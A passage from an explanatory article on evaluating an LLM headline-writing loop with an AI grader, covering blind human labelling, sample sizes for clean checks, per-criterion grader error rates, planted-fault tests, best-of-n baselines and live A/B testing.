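Neither test isolated the grader's effect. Both compared generated ads with template ads, so the result reflects the new writer, the product data, the advertising style and the filtering together. No group of shoppers saw ungraded generated ads, which might have done just as well or better.

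*Applying Large Language Models to Sponsored Search Advertising* also describes experiments in two real settings and reports that a system that kept people in the loop performed best. This result supports using the model with people, so a company that later removes the people can't rely on it.

### Labelling what customers will see

The bottle shop first needs human labels on headlines that the loop has released. Labels on first drafts aren't enough. In the example, 30% of first drafts were bad, compared with 12.5% of the headlines that passed immediately and 44% of those that passed after a rewrite. A shop that checked only the headlines that passed immediately would conclude that its headlines were much better than they were.

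Editors should label the headlines without seeing the scores, the grader's reasons or the number of rewrites. The sample should also include some headlines the grader rejected, because false rejections can't be estimated without them and editors might otherwise assume that every headline has already passed. Amazon's experience suggests having a second editor label part of the sample independently, particularly when faults are rare and easy to overlook.

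Some of these labels should go into a held-out set. Once someone rewrites the rubric to fix the grader's mistakes on particular headlines, the grader's performance on those headlines no longer shows how it will do on new ones. Liu and colleagues kept two such sets, one for choosing between versions of the prompt and a more carefully verified one for measuring the result.

### How many clean checks are enough

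Suppose an editor checks n randomly chosen headlines and finds nothing wrong. The true fault rate could still be above zero. If it is f, the chance of finding no faults is (1 − f)ⁿ, and the highest rate that remains plausible is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

```
(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05
f        ≈ 3 / n        (because ln 0.05 ≈ −3)
```

After 30 clean checks, up to about 10% of headlines could still be bad. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 clean checks. If the editor finds faults in n checks, the upper limit on the rate rises to about 4.7/n for one fault, 6.3/n for two and 7.8/n for three.

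A serious problem takes much less work to find. If 21 of the shop's 100 released headlines are bad, a random check of ten will find at least one bad headline more than 90% of the time. A small shop can therefore start with ten and check more only if those are clean. It could also just read all 100 if that is the only batch, so the calculation matters more for a loop that will keep producing headlines after the check.

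### Error rates for each criterion

A grader can have a low overall error rate and still be useless on one criterion. At Amazon, exaggerated claims accounted for 13.92% of the reviewers' rejections, or roughly 580 of the 150,000 ads. Liu and colleagues don't report how many of those the grader caught. It could have missed nearly all of them with little effect on the overall figure of 89.57%.

Ren and Ahn show that the same graders' reliability can vary widely from question to question. When Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 judged whether an answer reached a proper conclusion, their kappa was 0.93. When they judged whether the agent had claimed too much, it was only 0.21, and Opus flagged 53 cases while Sonnet flagged 15. Kappa measures only agreement between the models, so it doesn't show which one was right, but at least one of them is a poor judge of exaggeration, which is one of the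 most important criteria for marketing copy.

Studying rare faults by random sampling takes a large sample. A random 1,000 of Amazon's ads would contain only about four that the reviewers had rejected for exaggeration. The shop can instead insert faults into headlines its editors have approved, such as a false delivery claim, a wrong capacity or a phrase from the wrong brand. The grader then scores these alongside ordinary headlines. By the rule above, if it catches 30 out of 30 false delivery claims, its false-pass rate on such claims is probably below 10%.

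Ren and Ahn planted faults in the logs of a working agent to test what their release check could detect. The check reliably caught a rise of 1.5 percentage points in misused templates, but repeated user requests had to rise by 18.1 points before it detected the change. They warn that real faults may cluster in particular situations, whereas they placed theirs at random. Planted faults may also be more obvious than those a model produces on its own, so the shop should add natural examples as editors find them.

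### Comparison with cheaper ways of producing the same headlines

Even if the released headlines are good, the loop may not be the reason. The shop should compare the loop with a single draft from the same writer, written with the full rubric in the prompt, and with a method that uses the same budget to produce extra drafts.

In the example, the loop needs about 158 drafts and rewrites and as many gradings, or about 317 model calls, and it releases about 21 bad headlines. The shop could instead discard each headline that fails and write new ones until 100 have passed. If new drafts remain as good as the first batch, that takes about 139 drafts and 278 calls, and 12 or 13 of the released headlines are bad. This simpler method does better because it never tries to fix a difficult headline.

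This works for the bottle because one good headline can replace another. It might not work for Amazon, where every search term needs its own ads and a difficult term stays difficult for every new draft. Rewriting could also do better than this example assumes. The comparison is worth making because the shop can measure the numbers that determine the result.

This baseline is usually best-of-n, in which the writer produces several drafts for each item and the grader picks one. Mirzaei generated 16 independent answers to each question, then repeatedly drew smaller groups from them to estimate how well any number of attempts from one to 16 would do. He could then compare every method with extra sampling that used the same amount of compute. A shop could do the same with a pool of headlines, and its editors would have to label each headline only once.

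The grader's choice is worth testing against a simpler way of choosing. Mirzaei had models pick the best of eight answers they had written, and compared the pick with the most common of the eight. On two mathematics tests, the smallest model's picks scored 8.0 and 11.3 points lower than the most common answer. The largest model's picks scored 2.0 and 1.3 points lower, which was not statistically significant. Headlines have no most common answer, but the shop can compare the grader's pick with a random draft from the same group. If editors don't prefer the grader's pick when they can't tell which is which, the grader isn't improving the selection.

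### Testing claims about the audience

Human labels can establish that a headline is accurate and suits the brand. To claim that the loop's headlines also sell more bottles, the shop needs a randomised live test in which one group of shoppers sees ads from the loop and another sees ads made from single drafts. Both groups should see only ads that have passed the same factual check, so that the test doesn't expose customers to false promises.

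Testing the loop as a whole takes far less traffic than testing every headline. With the figures used earlier, it would need about 62,000 views in total instead of over 3 million. The actual number would be somewhat higher than 62,000 because views of the same headline aren't independent.

To test the grader's predictions of appeal, the shop would also have to show shoppers some accurate, on-brand headlines that the grader scored low for appeal. If shoppers click on these as often as on the high-scoring ones, the shop can drop appeal from the rubric.
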